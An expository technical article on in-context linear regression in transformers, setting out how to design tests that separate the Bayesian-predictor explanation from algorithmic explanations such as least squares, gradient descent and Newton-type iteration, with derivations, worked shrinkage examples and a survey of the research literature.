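# Tests that separate Bayesian from algorithmic explanations of in-context regression

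## In-context regression and the two explanations of it

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to carry out a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, made the ability famous. Given two French words with their English translations and then a third French word, it could supply the third translation. How networks do this is hard to study in language models, because the training text is so large and irregular that nobody can work out the best possible answer to a prompt. Much of the research has therefore moved to linear regression, a problem simple enough that the best answer has a formula.

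An in-context regression prompt contains n pairs (x, y), followed by one more x, the query. Each x is a list of d numbers, and each y is a single number. A hidden weight vector w relates them by y = w·x (the sum of the products of matching entries of w and x), sometimes with random noise added. Each w defines one task, and n is the context length. The network must predict the query's y without seeing w. In nearly all of this work the network is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which passes the prompt through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different positions in the prompt.

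Trained transformers do in-context regression well, and researchers explain their success in two ways. In the Bayesian explanation, the network's answer is an average over all the tasks that could have appeared in training, with each task weighted by its probability given the prompt. In the algorithmic explanation, the network runs a general fitting procedure on the examples, such as least squares or gradient descent.

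### The standard experiment

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context*, set up the experiment that most later work has copied. For each training prompt, they drew a new w from a standard Gaussian in d = 20 dimensions, drew the inputs from the same distribution, and computed each y without noise. The transformer reads the pairs in order and predicts each y before seeing it, so a single prompt of 41 pairs trains it at every context length from 0 to 40. The training loss is the squared error averaged over those positions. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, for a total of 32 million tasks, and used no text. The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have.

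Garg and colleagues then froze the transformer's weights and tested it on new tasks. They divided the squared error by d, so a model that always answers zero scores 1. The transformer scored 0.02 with 20 examples in the prompt and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares, which picks the weights that best fit the examples, scores exactly 0 with 20 or more examples, because 20 noiseless equations determine 20 unknowns. Two cruder methods, averaging the outputs of the nearest examples and estimating w by averaging y times x, did far worse than the transformer.

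Garg and colleagues tested whether the network could have stored its training tasks and looked up the closest one. Even the best of the 32 million training weight vectors would give an error of about 0.2 on a new task. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, and it reached a similar error to the original, although the best stored vector would now give about 0.5. They concluded that the model "encodes an algorithm", and they supported this with tests on altered prompts, where the model mostly stayed near least squares, though it did worse when the inputs were rescaled. The check is convincing evidence against lookup, but it does not identify the algorithm, and the error figures on ordinary prompts would look the same if the Bayesian explanation were right.

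### Why the ideal network is a Bayes predictor

The Bayesian explanation starts from the training loss. Fix a prompt P and let m be the network's answer to it. Many combinations of task and noise could have produced P, each with some probability, and averaged over all of them the squared error is

E[(y − m)² | P] = Var(y | P) + (E[y | P] − m)².

The first term does not depend on m. The second is zero when m equals E[y | P], the average of y given the prompt and the query. The training loss averages such expressions over prompts, so a network that is free to give any answer to any prompt minimises the loss by always giving this average, which is the Bayes predictor. It is computed by weighting each possible w by its prior probability and the likelihood of the examples given w, then averaging w·x for the query x.

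Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, call the two terms the posterior variance and the Bayes gap, and measure error against the noise-free value of y. The posterior variance is uncertainty that no method can remove. In the experiment of Garg and colleagues, it equals (20 − n)/20 for a context length n below 20, so with 10 examples no method can average below 0.5. From 20 examples on it is zero, so the transformer's errors of 0.02 and 0.0006 are entirely Bayes gap. Wakayama and Suzuki prove a bound on that gap that shrinks as the number and length of the training prompts grow. Their proof covers a simplified transformer whose attention weights all examples equally, with bounded inputs. For ordinary transformers, the argument establishes the target of training, but whether a given network reaches it is an empirical question.

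With Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise the Bayes predictor has a short formula. Let each entry of w have mean zero and variance τ², and let the noise on each y have variance σ². Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs as a column y. Up to a constant, the log-probability of w given the examples is

−‖y − Xw‖²/(2σ²) − ‖w‖²/(2τ²).

This is quadratic in w, so the distribution of w given the prompt is itself Gaussian, and its mean sits at its peak. Finding the peak means minimising ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

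ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, with λ = σ²/τ²,

where I is the identity matrix. Statisticians know this as ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the size of the weights. The penalty is heavy when the data are noisy or when tasks tend to have small weights, and in both cases it makes sense to trust the examples less. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning*, use the same formula, and when they varied σ² and τ² in training, the penalty that best matched their transformers moved with the ratio.

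As the noise goes to zero, λ does too, and ridge regression becomes least squares. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the limit is the one with the smallest norm. In the noiseless experiment of Garg and colleagues, least squares and the Bayes predictor are therefore the same function, so a transformer that matches one also matches the other, and no number of ordinary test prompts can distinguish the two explanations.

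### The rival procedures

The algorithmic explanation comes in several versions, because regression can be solved in several ways. Least squares in closed form is

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy,

where the raised plus sign marks the pseudo-inverse, a version of the matrix inverse that also works with too few examples and then yields the smallest weights that fit.

Gradient descent reaches the same answer gradually. It begins with w₀ = 0 and repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the squared error on the prompt:

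wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − (η/n) Xᵀ(Xwₖ − y).

With a fixed step size η, the weights have not fully reached the least-squares solution after k steps of gradient descent, and they have made the least progress along directions in which the inputs vary little. This matters for the tests because gradient descent stopped after a few steps computes a different function from least squares.

Preconditioned gradient descent replaces the single step size by a matrix Aₖ, which can take longer steps in some directions than in others:

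wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − (1/n) Aₖ Xᵀ(Xwₖ − y).

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, studied a single layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax that normally turns raw scores into positive weights summing to one. They proved that the parameters with the lowest possible training loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix multiplies the gradient. With many examples the matrix comes close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance, and with few examples an extra term shortens the step. The matrix is part of the trained weights, so it reflects the training distribution and stays the same from prompt to prompt.

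For inputs like those of Garg and colleagues, the optimal single step gives ŵ = Xᵀy/(n + d + 1). Its expected error, normalised as before, is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1). For 40 examples in 20 dimensions this is 0.34, on prompts that least squares solves exactly. A one-layer network of this kind therefore cannot be a Bayes predictor even on its own training distribution, although the Bayes predictor would minimise its training loss. The Bayesian explanation thus fails for small networks without any special test, but it is harder to test for networks large enough to come close to the Bayes predictor.

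Newton-type iteration spends its steps on the inverse of XᵀX and multiplies by Xᵀy to get the weights. With S = XᵀX and a starting guess M₀ = αS, where α is a small number set by the size of S,

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, and wₖ = MₖXᵀy.

Newton's method converges faster than gradient descent. Suppose that along some direction 90% of the least-squares weight is still missing, and that each gradient step multiplies the missing share by 0.9. Five gradient steps leave 53% missing. A Newton step squares the missing share, so five Newton steps leave about 3%. In general, according to *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the number of gradient steps grows in proportion to the condition number of S (the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue), while the number of Newton steps grows with the logarithm of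 that ratio. Plain gradient descent at one step per layer is therefore a hard way to explain a network that solves badly conditioned prompts in a dozen layers.

### Who has argued for which explanation

The Bayesian explanation came first and was originally about text. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) models documents as the output of a hidden Markov model, a random process that steps between unseen states and emits a word at each step. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian reading. In their model, a latent "concept" sets the probabilities for a whole document, so predicting the next word well means inferring the concept. A prompt of worked examples then lets the model infer the concept that the examples share. Xie and colleagues assumed that the language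 model fits its training distribution exactly, and proved that its answers become optimal as examples accumulate, provided that the right concept differs enough from the others. Their theorem describes an ideal predictor and does not explain how a transformer would do the inference.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, studied a setting closer to regression. They sampled artificial datasets from a chosen prior, hid some of the outputs, and trained a transformer to predict a probability distribution for each hidden value. They showed that the exact Bayesian answer under that prior gives the lowest possible loss. On Gaussian processes, a family of random smooth functions for which the exact answer is computable, the network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. They wanted a fast substitute for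 slow Bayesian computation, and their claim is only about the network's outputs. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, turned the idea into a hypothesis about in-context learning in general. They reported that large transformers often mimic the Bayes predictor but can depart from it on kinds of function absent from training.

Among the algorithmic explanations, Garg and colleagues made the weakest claim, since they named no algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues proved by construction that a transformer can carry out a gradient step, and also an exact ridge update that takes in one example at a time. They then compared trained networks with textbook methods and found that the best-fitting method changes with network depth. Their work is hard to classify as purely algorithmic, because they also report that their largest networks behave like Bayes predictors.

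In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) propose the boldest version of the algorithmic explanation, that in-context learning *is* gradient descent on a loss that the network builds from the prompt. They constructed weights that make one linear-attention layer perform one gradient step, trained such a layer on noiseless regression, and found that the trained weights matched the constructed ones after a simple rescaling. Averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. This is much stronger evidence about the network's procedure than a match between predictions, but it covers only one layer. Networks with several layers beat plain gradient descent, and matching them required a variant, GD++, that also transforms the inputs at every step. They say that the hypothesis has yet to be extended to noisy data, and they expect it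 to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

Fu and colleagues also favor an algorithmic explanation, but they dispute that the algorithm is gradient descent. They argue that full transformers approximate some second-order method that converges at a rate similar to Newton's method. The disagreement has lasted. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) summarizes the earlier work it reviews as finding that the solver is "basically the gradient descent algorithm", except for part of Akyürek and colleagues' work.

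### Function and procedure

A Bayesian account gives a function from prompts to outputs, while an algorithmic account gives the sequence of operations that produces each output. Akyürek and colleagues borrow this distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the computational level of explanation (what a system computes) from the algorithmic level (how it computes it).

Different procedures can compute the same function. A program can do ridge regression by inverting a matrix, by updating its solution one example at a time, or by running gradient descent on the penalised error until it converges, and all three give the same results on every prompt. So a transformer could produce the outputs of a Bayes predictor by running Newton's method. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning* (2026) similarly treats the Bayesian and gradient-descent explanations as two views to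 be connected.

Comparing predictions can only distinguish methods that compute different functions. The usual measure is the squared prediction difference, which Akyürek and colleagues define as the average squared gap between two methods' predictions on the same prompts. By design, it does not measure how the methods reach those predictions. Telling matrix inversion from a long run of gradient descent therefore requires looking inside the network. Telling the Bayes predictor from least squares, or from two steps of gradient descent, requires prompts on which their predictions differ.

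For large networks, prompts that separate the two explanations mostly lie outside the training distribution. Consider a problem with one input dimension in which inputs, weights and noise all have variance 1, so that λ = 1. With 40 examples, XᵀX is about 40, and the Bayes predictor multiplies the least-squares estimate by about 40/41, a difference that the network's error can easily hide. If the inputs at test time are a tenth as large, XᵀX falls to about 0.4, and the Bayes predictor shrinks the least-squares estimate to about 0.4/1.4, or 29%, of its value. A network that matched both methods on the training distribution can no longer match both.

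On prompts unlike those in its training, the network may match neither explanation. Training rewards the Bayes predictor's answers only on the prompts that training produces, and the derivation above guarantees nothing for other prompts. Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the Bayes gap loosens as the test inputs move away from the training inputs. Extending the Bayesian account to unfamiliar prompts therefore requires a further hypothesis, that the network still applies the prior it was trained on. The algorithmic account needs a similar one, that the procedure still runs with the same constants. The choice of prior can also be contested. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), networks trained on a long but finite list of tasks solved tasks that were not on the list, which the Bayes predictor for that list cannot do.

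## Working out where the explanations predict different answers

Most of the work in a separating test comes before anyone runs the network. Each explanation becomes a formula once the tester has settled its details, and the formulas show on which prompts the explanations disagree. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down each rival as an exact function from prompts to predictions.
2. Fix its free settings, such as a step size, on prompts like those in training.
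3. Leave the settings alone and compute every rival's predictions under each candidate change: more examples, larger inputs, noisier outputs and so on.
4. Keep the changes that push the predictions apart by more than the network's ordinary error, and run the network on those.

The tester should make the choice at step 4 without using the network's answers. If a tester tries twenty changes and reports only the five on which the network's answers came close to those of a favoured rival explanation, the agreement is mostly luck.

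Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, worked in this order, though on sequences of symbols rather than regression. In one experiment, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently of each other. They trained transformers on such sequences and then, at test time, scrambled which symbol stood for which pair. A Bayes predictor that still assumes the training arrangement cannot use the link that the scrambling creates between the two values. They calculated that it should eventually lose 2.237 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knows the true source. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayes predictor was losing 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309. The match is informative because the transformer could easily have missed that number.

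Another of their tests was weaker. They changed the rules for one value or for both midway through a sequence. The Bayes predictor implies that changing both carries exactly twice the penalty of changing one, and the transformer matched this. But they point out that any predictor that treats the two values separately and in the same way would show the same doubling.

### Naming the rivals exactly

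The Bayes predictor depends on what information the tester assumes it has. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) compares trained networks with four Bayesian references, which differ in how they do the inference and in what information they have at test time. All four use the correct model of how the data arise, so they are good benchmarks for the best achievable accuracy. But under a distribution shift, a predictor that is given information about the shift is a poor hypothesis about the network, which has only what it learned in training. The Bayesian predictor in a shift test should therefore keep the training prior and the training noise level. A similar choice arises when training uses a finite list of tasks. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) computes both ridge regression and the finite-task Bayes predictor, whose prior is that list. The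 finite-task predictor is optimal for the training tasks but not for new ones.

The training target can also make the two explanations predict the same answers. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), a small transformer learned to output the least-squares estimate itself instead of the query's y. The average of that target given the prompt is the least-squares estimate under any prior, so the Bayes predictor and least squares agree on every prompt that training can produce. Comparing predictions on those prompts cannot favour either explanation. The paper instead examines the weights, which in some trained networks mainly implement a closed-form solver, with some other mechanism improving the fit. It tests only queries from the training distribution and leaves queries from outside it to future work.

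Gradient descent requires choosing a step size, a number of steps, and whether the gradient sums or averages the examples' errors. Papers often pass over the last choice. Akyürek and colleagues use the sum, while Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, use the average. Fu and colleagues define the loss as an average but later write the update as a sum. At a fixed context length, the choice only rescales the step size. When the context length changes, summed and averaged gradient descent become different algorithms, so the claim that the network "does gradient descent" is too vague to test.

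### How much of the least-squares estimate each method keeps

All the methods so far can be compared by their shrinkage factors. Let v be a unit eigenvector of S = XᵀX with eigenvalue s, and let b be the component of Xᵀy along v. Then s is the sum of the squared inputs along v, so it grows with the number of examples and with how much they vary in that direction. The least-squares weight along v is b/s. A method's shrinkage factor along v is the fraction of b/s that it keeps, which is 1 for least squares.

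Ridge regression puts the weight at b/(s + λ), so its factor is

s/(s + λ).

For gradient descent on the summed loss, let cₖ be the weight along v after k steps. Each step replaces cₖ by cₖ − η(scₖ − b). Subtracting b/s from both sides gives

cₖ₊₁ − b/s = (1 − ηs)(cₖ − b/s),

so every step multiplies the remaining distance to the least-squares value by 1 − ηs. Starting from c₀ = 0, the factor after k steps is

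1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ.

Averaging the loss replaces η by η/n.

The Newton-type iteration starts from M₀ = αS, and every Mₖ has the same eigenvectors as S. If mₖ is the eigenvalue of Mₖ along v, the update mₖ₊₁ = 2mₖ − smₖ² turns 1 − smₖ into its own square:

1 − smₖ₊₁ = (1 − smₖ)².

Since m₀ = αs, the factor after k steps is

1 − (1 − αs²)^(2ᵏ).

Fu and colleagues give the starting scale as α = 2/‖SSᵀ‖, which is 2 divided by the square of the largest eigenvalue of S. Along the direction with that eigenvalue, 1 − αs² is then exactly −1. Its square is 1, so the formula gives a factor of 0 at every step from the first onward. Using a slightly smaller α to compute the rival explanation's predictions avoids this problem.

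Along a direction in which the examples do not vary, s is zero and all these methods leave the weight at zero.

The formulas also show why ridge regression and gradient descent are hard to tell apart. Many small gradient steps give a factor close to 1 − e^(−kηs). If the total step length kη equals 1/λ, this factor and ridge regression's s/(s + λ) are both close to s/λ for small s, and both approach 1 for large s. They differ by at most about 0.20, when s is near 2.5λ, so inputs that put s in that region separate the two methods best. Prompts with very many examples or very little information are nearly useless for this.

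### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the input has one dimension, the weights and noise both have variance 1 (so λ = 1), and every training prompt has four examples with inputs of +1 or −1. The sum of squared inputs, s, is then always 4, and ridge regression multiplies the least-squares estimate by 4/5. One gradient step does the same with η = 0.2 on the summed loss or η = 0.8 on the averaged loss. So does one Newton step if its starting scale adapts to the prompt, with α = 0.553/s². These four methods give the same answer on every training prompt, so no amount of training-like data can distinguish them.

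With the settings fixed, the shrinkage factors under a few changes are:

| Prompt | s | Ridge | One step, summed loss | One step, averaged loss | One Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 examples, inputs ±1 (training) | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 examples, inputs ±1 | 8 | 0.889 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 examples, inputs ±2 | 16 | 0.94 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 examples, inputs ±0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

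Least squares has a factor of 1 in every row. When the context doubles from four to eight examples, the Bayes predictor gives the data more weight and its factor rises to 0.889. The summed gradient doubles, so a step of the old size overshoots the least-squares value by 60%. The averaged gradient does not grow, and its factor stays at 0.8. Doubling the context length therefore separates the summed step from all the other predictors. It does not separate the averaged step from the Newton step, but rescaling the inputs does.

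To separate two explanations, the gap between their predictions must be large relative to the network's own errors. In this example the least-squares estimate has variance 1 + 1/n. With eight examples and the query still ±1, the average squared gap between ridge regression and the summed step is about 0.57, which is easy to detect. Between ridge regression and the averaged step it is only 0.009. Akyürek and colleagues found a squared gap of up to 0.01, after normalising for dimension, between their best network and least squares on ordinary noiseless prompts. Errors of that size would make the second comparison inconclusive at n = 8. The gap between ridge regression and the averaged step rises to 0.03 at n = 40, and to 0.18 with four inputs of ±0.5 and a query of ±1.

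The coincidence is exact when all inputs have the same size. With Gaussian inputs, s changes from prompt to prompt, so no fixed step is right for all of them. Wu and colleagues extended the optimal single step of Ahn and colleagues to noisy outputs. In one dimension, with all variances equal to 1 and n = 4, their formula gives an averaged step of 4/7, or 0.57, compared with 0.8 for constant-size inputs. The step is shorter because overshooting on prompts with large inputs adds a lot of error. With this step, the one-layer model's expected squared error, measured against the noise-free answer, is 0.43, compared with 0.27 for ridge regression. Ordinary training prompts are therefore enough to separate the two, as they were for the noiseless one-layer network. Wu and colleagues prove that the one-layer model's error is close to that of ridge regression, in their sense of matching rates, when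 training and test prompts have similar lengths, and that it may be worse otherwise.

A tester who trains the network can also change the training distribution, and *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning* gives a reason to do so. Its theory covers very long prompts and networks that can pass only a limited amount of information between examples. With a Gaussian prior on the regression weights w, several layers do no better than one layer that can pass the same total amount. With a tree-shaped prior, in which one coordinate of w determines which others can be non-zero, deeper networks do better because later layers can look for the coordinates that earlier layers have made likely. An experiment with Gaussian weights cannot detect this layer-by-layer search, because the search gives no advantage there.

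### Two measures of agreement

Most studies compare a network with a formula through one of two measures from Akyürek and colleagues. One is the squared prediction difference. For methods A₁ and A₂, examples D and a query x, it is

SPD(A₁, A₂) = E[(A₁(D, x) − A₂(D, x))²].

Akyürek and colleagues average over prompts from the training distribution. A tester can instead average over changed prompts, which is the average that matters for separating the two explanations.

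The implicit linear weight difference compares weights. A transformer does not output a weight vector, so Akyürek and colleagues recover one. They hold the examples D fixed, put many different queries to the network, and fit a straight-line rule to its answers by least squares. The result, ŵ, is the weight vector that the network behaves as if it had. The measure is the average squared distance between two methods' vectors:

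ILWD(A₁, A₂) = E[‖ŵ₁ − ŵ₂‖²].

The squared prediction difference is a single number, so it cannot show in which direction two methods differ. It also gives little weight to directions in which queries rarely vary. The average over prompts may be small even if the methods disagree strongly on 5% of them. This is a serious weakness here, because the prompts that separate the explanations are usually rare.

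The weight difference shows the directions in which two predictors differ, but, as Akyürek and colleagues note, it compares only the closest linear predictors. Suppose a network answers wx + x² where least squares answers wx. If the queries are symmetric around zero, the x² term doesn't change the fitted slope, so the weight difference is zero even though the network disagrees with least squares on almost every query.

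Reporting both the squared prediction difference and the weight difference solves part of the problem. When queries are standard Gaussian and the comparison method is linear, the squared prediction difference equals the weight difference plus the network's departure from any linear rule. If the two differ, the network's predictions are not linear in the query, which is evidence against least squares, gradient descent and ridge regression. On a mixture of linear and nonlinear tasks, Wakayama and Suzuki measured the squared difference between the network's predictions and the Bayes predictions. They also recovered the regression coefficients implied by the network's outputs, and these followed the Bayesian coefficients too.

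A single average of the recovered weights hides how shrinkage varies by direction. Dividing their component along each eigenvector of S by the least-squares component gives a shrinkage factor for that direction. A prompt in 20 dimensions with enough examples gives 20 of these factors, each at a different eigenvalue s. Plotted against s, they should lie on the curve s/(s + λ) if the network computes the Bayes predictor and on 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ if it runs k gradient steps. The ratio is unreliable where the least-squares component is close to zero, so the tester needs many prompts or should drop those components.

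Fu and colleagues use a third kind of measure, the cosine of the angle between two methods' recovered weights or between their errors. The cosine between weights ignores length, so in one dimension, a method that multiplies the least-squares estimate by 0.8 and one that multiplies it by 1.6 have a cosine of 1. Fu and colleagues report making the same observations with Euclidean distance, so the choice of measure probably did not drive their result. But length is most of what distinguishes ridge regression from least squares.

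### Prompts that training never produces

The table above lists a ridge factor for inputs of ±2 and ±0.5, but the training distribution does not determine a Bayes predictor for those inputs. Every training input in that example was +1 or −1, where x and x³ are equal, so y = wx plus noise and y = wx³ plus noise produce exactly the same training prompts. At x = 2, the first rule gives 2w and the second 8w. The ridge formula applies there only if the tester assumes that the linear rule continues beyond the training inputs. If training prompts always had four examples, the row with eight also requires an assumption, that the extra examples come from the same task and are generated in the same way.

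Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) point out in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* that the posterior is the joint probability divided by the probability of the input, so it "is simply not defined" where training gives the input no probability. To show what networks do in that case, they trained 100 small feed-forward classifiers, not transformers, to answer 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1, varying only the random seed. All 100 were right on the two training inputs but disagreed widely between them. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the training inputs gave the whole interval some probability and made the networks' behaviour there much more predictable.

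Output noise gives a small probability even to a prompt that no training task fits well, so the Bayes predictor is still defined and can be computed. Müller and colleagues trained transformers on sine curves of a single frequency with different offsets, then gave them points from a sine of another frequency. No offset fits these points, so the posterior spreads over many offsets and the average prediction is nearly a flat line. The transformers also predicted a nearly flat line, whereas a flexible curve-fitting procedure would have followed the points. A Bayesian explanation should be able to predict strange answers like this from the training distribution alone.

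The agreement weakens as the prompts become less likely. In another experiment, the training functions each had a single step up or down, and the test data went up and then down again. Müller and colleagues moved the levels further apart, which made the data less probable under the prior, though the posterior remained defined throughout. The transformer stayed close to the posterior while the data were fairly likely, then fell back on something like copying the nearest example. They note that a network cannot distinguish a probability of zero from one so small that training never produced a case. In practice, the trap therefore covers very improbable data as well as impossible data, and the threshold depends on the network and how long it trained. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025), a position paper in favour of training networks to do Bayesian prediction, acknowledges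 that such networks can be poor approximations inside the support of the prior and that they sometimes generalise beyond it. It calls the reasons for the failures an open challenge.

Even where the formula applies, its answers on unlikely prompts depend heavily on how much probability the prior gives to extreme tasks. In the earlier example with four inputs of ±1, suppose the prior on w has mean 0 and variance 1 and is either Gaussian, Laplace (which has heavier tails) or uniform (which has no tails). When the least-squares estimate is 1, the Bayes predictors estimate w as 0.80, 0.69 and 0.93 respectively. When it is 10, they estimate w as 8.0, 9.6 and 1.7. The Gaussian predictor shrinks both estimates by the same fraction, the Laplace predictor barely shrinks the larger one, and the uniform predictor cannot go outside the prior's range. A tester who assumes a Gaussian prior for a network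 trained on a different task distribution can therefore get the Bayesian predictions for extreme prompts badly wrong.

Trained networks are sensitive to this too. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) trained networks with Student-t priors, whose tail heaviness is set by one parameter. Heavy-tailed training gave lower error than light-tailed training when the test tasks shifted away from the training ones, but higher error on tasks like those in training. The Bayes predictors in the example above show the same tradeoff. The heavy-tailed networks also needed more training tasks to catch up. Least squares has no prior, so a network that ran it would behave identically after either kind of training.

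If the prior excludes the true task, a Bayesian predictor can become less accurate as it sees more examples. Müller and colleagues worked out an example in which the prior allows a coin to land heads with probability 0.3 or 0.6, but the coin is fair. Before any tosses, the Bayes predictor gives heads a probability of 0.45, an error of 0.05. As tosses accumulate, its estimate settles on 0.6, the nearer of the two wrong options, and the error doubles to 0.1. Ordinary least squares on a linear task does not get worse with more examples in this way. Error that rises with context length on tasks outside the prior is therefore a distinctive prediction of the Bayesian explanation. It cannot occur with a Gaussian prior on w, however, because that prior excludes no task.

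These points limit what a failure under shift can prove. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless problems with 20 equations in 5 unknowns, then changed the distribution of the outputs while keeping the same kind of input matrix. This change does not hurt least squares or gradient descent. Both are linear in y, so doubling every output doubles every prediction and leaves the relative error the same. The transformer's error, however, grew sharply. The paper takes this as evidence that the transformer is not running a standard numerical algorithm. That inference is sound for the network as a whole, because a network that computed least squares on every prompt could not fail this way.

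The transformer's failure to match least squares does not support the Bayesian explanation. If the training weights came from a Gaussian, or from any distribution that gives every weight vector some density, then with 20 noiseless equations for 5 unknowns the Bayes predictor recovers the true weights exactly, as least squares does. The transformer therefore failed to match the Bayes predictor too. That leaves a network that approximates the answer shared by both explanations where training made it do so, and computes no particular function elsewhere. Alternatively, the network may run a reasonable procedure on numbers that its early layers distort when they become too large, which a test of predictions alone would not reveal.

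Some algorithmic explanations imply failure when the input distribution changes. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) analysed the training of a simplified transformer and found that it fails under such a shift. It also reports that larger nonlinear transformers cope better, particularly after training on varied input distributions. Wu and colleagues describe the simplified model, a trained single-layer linear one, as one preconditioned gradient step, and the shrinkage factor explains why this algorithm fails. With many examples, the preconditioning matrix is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance, so the factor is close to 1. If the test inputs are twice as large, s is four times as large but the trained step is unchanged, so the factor becomes about 4. A failure under shift therefore refutes the claim that a network runs least squares, but testing whether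 it runs a procedure whose constants come from training requires comparing the size of the failure with the calculated size.

### Settings, seeds and the size of the fit

Refitting settings on the test prompts can remove the disagreement a test relies on without anyone noticing. In the one-dimensional example, the summed gradient step keeps 1.6 at eight examples, while the Bayes predictor keeps 0.889. If the step size is refit on the eight-example prompts, it becomes 0.111 and the gradient step matches the Bayes predictor exactly, so the test no longer separates them. Step 2 of the procedure therefore fixes the settings on training-like prompts, and step 3 leaves them unchanged.

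The explanations also differ in how much can be adjusted to fit the network. The Bayes predictor for Gaussian weights and noise has nothing to fit, because λ is the ratio of two numbers that the tester chose when generating the training data. Gradient descent has a step size and a number of steps to fit, and a preconditioned step in 20 dimensions has a matrix with 400 entries. Fu and colleagues fit the number of steps after the fact, by matching each transformer layer to whichever number of Newton or gradient steps resembles it most. They rely mainly on how that number grows from layer to layer, which is harder to produce by fitting. If a flexible explanation matches the network a little better than a rigid one on the prompts used for fitting, that is weak evidence for it. The evidence is much stronger if it still matches on new kinds of prompt with the same settings.

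A tester can fit the step size either by minimising error on the training task, which gives the best algorithm of its type, or by bringing the algorithm's answers as close as possible to the network's. Matching the network gives the algorithmic explanation its best chance, so it is the fairer option when the tester hopes to reject that explanation. Testers should report which method they used and check the fit on held-out prompts.

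Training several copies of the network from different random seeds takes little compute for models of this size, and it shows how much the answers depend on the seed. The loss pushes all copies towards the same function on training-like prompts but not on changed prompts, as Müller and colleagues showed with 100 classifiers. If the answers of five copies are spread between the two explanations' predictions, then neither explanation describes what training produces, and a study that trained only one copy could have found a clear win for either. Feder and Urbanke trained several of their models twice and report both runs, but acknowledge that some of their comparison models had a single run. They also gave every predictor the same test sequences and took the difference between predictors on each sequence before averaging, which removes the variation that comes from some sequences being harder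 than others. The same pairing works for regression prompts.

Finally, the explanation that best matches a network may still match it poorly. Akyürek and colleagues found that, of the textbook methods they compared, a single gradient step came closest to their one-layer networks, "though not well-approximated in an absolute sense". In the row of the table with inputs of ±0.5, a network that keeps 0.33 of the least-squares estimate is nearer to the gradient step (0.20) than to the Bayes predictor (0.50), but it is far from both and probably computes something else. Reports of such tests should therefore give the network's distance from each predictor, the distance between the predictors, and the spread between seeds.

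## Changing the noise, and mixing noise levels or function families in training

For Gaussian weights and noise, the noise level affects the Bayes predictor only through the ridge penalty λ = σ²/τ². This suggests training a network at one noise level, testing it at another, and finding the ridge penalty that best reproduces its answers.

### Testing at an unfamiliar noise level

In the earlier one-dimensional example, with four inputs of ±1 and with weights and training noise of variance 1, ridge regression keeps 0.8 of the least-squares estimate. If the noise variance of the test prompts rises to 4, ridge regression matched to the new noise would use λ = 4 and keep 0.5. The Bayes predictor for the training distribution still uses the training noise variance, so it keeps 0.8. A gradient step tuned in training also keeps 0.8, since the network's frozen weights fix the step size. Least squares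 keeps the full estimate at both noise levels. For given inputs, all three methods predict with a linear combination of the labels (the y values), and its coefficients do not depend on the noise in the test prompts.

The test therefore cannot separate the Bayesian explanation from tuned gradient descent. It can detect a procedure that estimates the noise from the scatter of the examples around the fitted line and uses that estimate to set its penalty. If a network trained at a single noise level did this, both explanations would be wrong in their usual forms.

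The best-fitting penalty can change a little with the noise even when the network has not adapted. Suppose a network takes one gradient step with η = 0.2 on the summed loss, and the sum of squared inputs, s, is 1 in half of the prompts and 4 in the rest. To match the step, ridge regression needs λ = 4 where s = 1 and λ = 1 where s = 4, so the best single λ lies in between. Noise inflates the least-squares estimates most where s is small, so those prompts count for more in the fit as the noise rises. With weight variance 1, the best-fitting penalty is 2.25 at noise variance 1 and 2.50 at noise variance 4, although the network does the same computation in both cases. Full adaptation would move the penalty from 1 to 4.

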